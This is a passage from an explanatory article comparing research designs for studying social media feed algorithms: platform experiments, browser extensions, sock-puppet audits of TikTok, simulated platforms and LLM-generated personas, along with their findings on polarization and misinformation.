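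Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration, called the studies rigorous. But Iyer reports that Wagner also said Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

### A control group whose feed changed

Meta also changed Facebook's ordinary algorithm while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. These measures altered the control group's feed, but Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

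Bagchi and colleagues used a separate data set from Meta to compare views of more than a thousand news sources. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period from election day, November 3, into March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found a larger share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the measures may explain much of the algorithm's apparent advantage.

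Without the emergency measures, the ranked feed's advantage would probably shrink but not disappear. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the ranked feed normally contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the measures cut that to 76, the chronological feed would contain about 129, because 76 is 40.9% less than 129. Without the measures, the ranked feed would still have 22% fewer untrustworthy posts than the chronological feed. This calculation is only a rough guide. It assumes that the measures lowered the ranked feed's figure throughout the experiment, but the fall began almost six weeks after the experiment started. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

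The consequences for polarization are harder to estimate. If Facebook's normal feed is more divisive than the one people saw that autumn, switching to chronological order might reduce polarization in a way the experiment missed. Guess and colleagues warned in their original article that an alternative other than chronological order might have produced different results. That does not answer the criticism, which concerns the Facebook algorithm they replaced. The study of like-minded sources is less exposed to this problem because both of its groups had ranked feeds, but its data also come from an unusual period on Facebook.

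Bagchi and colleagues also note that researchers register their plans in advance, while platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms. A company that knows it is being studied could temporarily improve its feed. A browser study has the same weakness if the platform knows about it. But an extension that saves every original slate would at least record a sudden fall in untrustworthy posts, even if nobody outside the company could explain it.

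### Laboratory feeds and a copy of YouTube

In a laboratory study, the researchers supply the whole feed and can change one feature at a time. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's trending feed and asked them to pick posts they would like to read more about. Each screenshot had ten posts, which the researchers rotated so that every post appeared in every position with mostly the same neighbours. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of being chosen by about 40%. Few participants said position had influenced them, and a post's position did not change how trustworthy, relevant or well made they found it. The effect of position on choice is hard to isolate in a real feed because the algorithm usually puts the most appealing posts at the top.

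*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four experiments with 8,883 people on a website built to look like YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched for one group, and two did for the other. Participants could skip ahead after 30 seconds of a video, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

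The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly affected their opinions. The two exceptions came from the same experiment, where slanted recommendations made views on the minimum wage more conservative, by 0.03 points on a scale from 0 to 1 among conservatives and by 0.05 points among moderates who had started with a conservative video. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to a sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. Which sequence people saw had no substantial effect on their opinions either.

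The researchers acknowledge that months of viewing might have a different effect, but argue that 23 minutes is a fairly long exposure. In comparable persuasion experiments published in the same journal, the median was 101 seconds, and many of those found strong effects. But what the groups in the YouTube study watched differed much less than 23 minutes of exposure suggests. Slanted recommendations raised the share of chosen videos that were like-minded by 6 percentage points for committed liberals and 12 for committed conservatives. Over four choices, that is only a quarter to half of a video per person. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a modest slant does little in one sitting, but they tell us little about the effect of watching a strongly one-sided selection of videos.

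The opinion questions were sensitive enough to detect persuasion, since moderates' opinions shifted when the researchers randomly assigned them a liberal or a conservative first video. A simulated platform can thus separate the effect of one video from the effect of the recommendations that follow it, which is difficult on the real YouTube.

### Why small browser effects can coexist with these results

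Length of exposure explains little of the difference in results between the browser experiments and Meta's experiments. Ten days of changed feeds on X had a detectable effect, while three months of changed feeds on Facebook did not.

A more likely explanation is that the experiments changed different content. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, Quattrociocchi argues that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, whereas targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The post counts support this. The X experiment removed about 15 hostile posts from the average participant's day, while Nyhan and colleagues' treated group saw only 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day, out of more than 250. The chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half, but such content made up only about 3% of the ranked feed, so the reduction was probably about four posts a day or fewer. The studies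 defined hostility and incivility differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The participants also differed. About a third of the posts that people in the X experiment saw were political, several times the share for a typical Facebook user. A treatment aimed at political hostility has little to remove from a feed with few political posts.

How much the Meta results contradict the browser results also depends on how small an effect the Meta studies can exclude. Nyhan and colleagues say they can confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each attitude. In the three-platform browser experiment, that would be about four degrees in the gap between people's ratings of the two parties, which is larger than the effect in either browser experiment. But for affective polarization, they report that their study could detect an effect as small as 0.019 standard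 deviations, or about 0.7 degrees if the answers were similarly spread out. Reducing like-minded content on Facebook therefore probably had less effect than reducing hostile content on X.

The browser results may also be overestimates, since both were only narrowly significant. The most plausible reading of all these studies is that a few months of different ranking changes affective polarization by at most two or three degrees, and possibly not at all, with larger effects when the new ranking removes a lot of hostility. Settling the question would require a platform to let researchers move hostile posts down in the phone feeds of tens of thousands of people.

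Other attitudes may respond differently. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed moved some people's policy opinions to the right but did not change affective polarization. A study that measures only warmth towards the parties would not detect this shift.

### How long a sock-puppet finding lasts

Researchers can use a sock puppet to test what an algorithm would show a certain kind of user, but the results can soon become outdated. A sock puppet also has no political attitudes to measure.

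*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* describes an attempt to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies, including one that Boeker and Urman had done more than three years before. The researchers needed about nine person-months just to get the audit running again. TikTok had changed the structure of its pages and added livestreams and hour-long videos, which the old software could not handle. The new bots worked in pairs, and each bot watched up to 250 videos per session in four sessions about a day apart.

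Boeker and Urman had found that following an account influenced recommendations most. In early 2025, the time spent watching a video mattered most, but TikTok may not have changed its priorities. When the researchers requested the data TikTok held on their bots, they found signs that the platform had sometimes not taken likes and follows into account. The follow button on the website also did not seem to work, even for ordinary accounts. Without these checks, the researchers might have reported that TikTok ignores whom people follow.

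The conclusions also depended on the researchers' choice of measure and on details such as the bots' topics of interest. The researchers got the same results when they repeated some of the tests within a short time, so the findings were reliable as a description of TikTok in early 2025. They may not apply to TikTok a few years later or to bots with other habits. *Beyond the Checkbox* also warns that small choices, such as account settings or session length, can change an audit's conclusions.

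Browser experiments go out of date in the same way, and repeating them costs more because researchers have to recruit people again. Sock puppets are better suited to regular monitoring, provided someone pays to maintain the software.

### Testing what TikTok shows to children

Sock puppets can also take the place of people whom researchers should not or cannot recruit. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. To test compliance with a panel, researchers would have to record children's feeds, and they would have no adults with identical interests to compare the children with.

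Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, created such twins on TikTok. They ran three pairs of accounts for ten days. Each pair consisted of a minor and an adult with the same interests, gender and location. AI models classified 1,346 of the 7,095 videos the accounts received as containing commercial content. Some were formal advertisements, which TikTok is paid to show. Others promoted a product without any payment to TikTok, for example because a brand had paid the creator, and only some of these carried the required label.

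The minors' accounts received few formal advertisements, and these showed no sign of profiling. But the other promotional videos, especially the unlabelled ones, closely matched the minors' interests. Solarova and colleagues estimate that this profiling was five to eight times as strong as in formal advertising to adults. Under the law, a promotion is an advertisement only if the platform is paid to show it, so TikTok appears to have complied with the rule while its ordinary recommendations showed children targeted marketing.

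Three pairs are enough to show that this kind of profiling happens, but not how common it is across TikTok. The audit also cannot show whether children recognize the videos as marketing or buy anything as a result.

### Users simulated by language models

Language models can make sock puppets more varied. Chen and colleagues used a model to generate personas with weekly schedules and browsing histories, then made versions of each that differed mainly in one trait, such as age. When they loaded these histories into a browser, similar personas received similar advertisements and very different personas received different ones. Experts judged the personas consistent and believable, apart from some errors and stereotyping.

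A believable persona may still behave unlike a real person. If a model makes every simulated Republican click on the angriest posts, an auditor will overestimate how different the two parties' feeds are. The comparison with Yu and colleagues' YouTube experiment, described earlier, is more informative because it tested behaviour. The simulation reproduced the direction of the effect but not its size.

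Simulated users may be good enough for choosing which of 20 possible rankers to test on people. They are a poor basis for claims about polarization, because the real effects are only a degree or two and a simulation could easily be wrong by more than that. A simulated Democrat's report of feeling warmer towards Republicans also doesn't measure a change in any real person's feelings.

### When everyone's feed changes

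Browser experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people scattered across a platform with millions of users, so the feeds of participants' friends usually stay the same. Most of the Meta experiments had the same limitation despite their size. As Iyer notes, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked, and those friends may have been reacting to what the algorithm showed them.

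The blogger squidgetx (2023), in *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, recalls a similar test at a social media company. The company turned off ranking for a small share of users for a few weeks. Those users spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts, which an internal report treated as proof that ranking was good for users. But they were still reading posts written for a ranked feed. If the company had turned off ranking for everyone, people might have written different posts.

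The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that the feedback creators get from their audience is "by far the largest effect" of social media, and that researchers who experiment on individual users are looking for effects in the wrong place. Chan and colleagues cite research that partly supports his view, in which people who suddenly became popular posted more often and made their posts more like the ones that had succeeded. This is evidence that creators adapt to feedback, but not that their adaptation is the largest effect of social media.

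Suppose a new ranking halves the number of hostile posts each person sees. In an experiment on a few thousand people, the users who write those posts hardly notice, and the measured reduction is 50%. If the platform applies the ranking to everyone, those users get far fewer replies. If they then write 20% fewer hostile posts, people will see 40% as many as before (0.5 × 0.8), a reduction of 60%.

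Stray and colleagues expect their rankers to reduce polarization more if platforms adopt them, partly for this reason. They may be right, but creators could also adapt in ways that weaken the effect. If a ranker penalizes insults, some creators will learn to express the same contempt politely, and the classifier will miss it. They have no reason to do so during a small experiment, so its results may make the ranker look more effective than it would be across a whole platform.

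To study such effects, a platform would have to change the feeds of whole communities, such as everyone in randomly chosen cities, and compare them with communities whose feeds it didn't change. Without the platform's help, researchers can compare periods before and after a change that applied to everyone, as Bagchi and colleagues did. Their estimate includes the effects of how publishers and users reacted, but they had no control group. They acknowledge that a surge in election misinformation may have affected the estimate.

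### What only the platform can count

An extension records the posts that X showed Nora, but not the hundreds of other candidate posts that X did not show her. Platform data can fill part of this gap. In another study from the Meta project, researchers followed political news links among 208 million American Facebook users. For each link, they counted the people who could have seen it, those who saw it and those who engaged with it. Liberals and conservatives became more separated at each step. A browser study would have missed the first group, so it could not have shown how much separation arose between what was available and what people saw. Even these data do not isolate the algorithm's effect, because what people could have seen depended on the friends, pages and groups they had chosen.

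Other study designs can handle phones more easily. Kaplan and colleagues, who note that about two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, ran their sock puppets in the real app on simulated Android phones. This method works for accounts that researchers control, but it can't record what ordinary participants see on their own phones.

The table compares the designs as researchers have mostly used them so far.

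| Question | Simulated platform | Sock puppets | Browser experiment | Experiment run with the platform | Before-and-after study of a platform-wide change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the algorithm show real users? | No | No | Yes, in the browser | Yes | Yes, usually as totals |
| How does one trait or action change the feed? | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, if the platform agrees | No |
| Does a different feed change people's attitudes? | Yes, over minutes | No | Yes, over days or months | Yes, over months | Only with repeated surveys |
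| What happens on phones? | No | Yes, with special software | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if the data include them |
| What could the platform have shown instead? | Yes, because researchers choose the items | No | No | Yes, if the platform shares the data | Yes, if the platform shares the data |
| What happens when everyone's feed changes and creators adapt? | No | No | No | Only if it changes whole communities | Yes, but other events may interfere |
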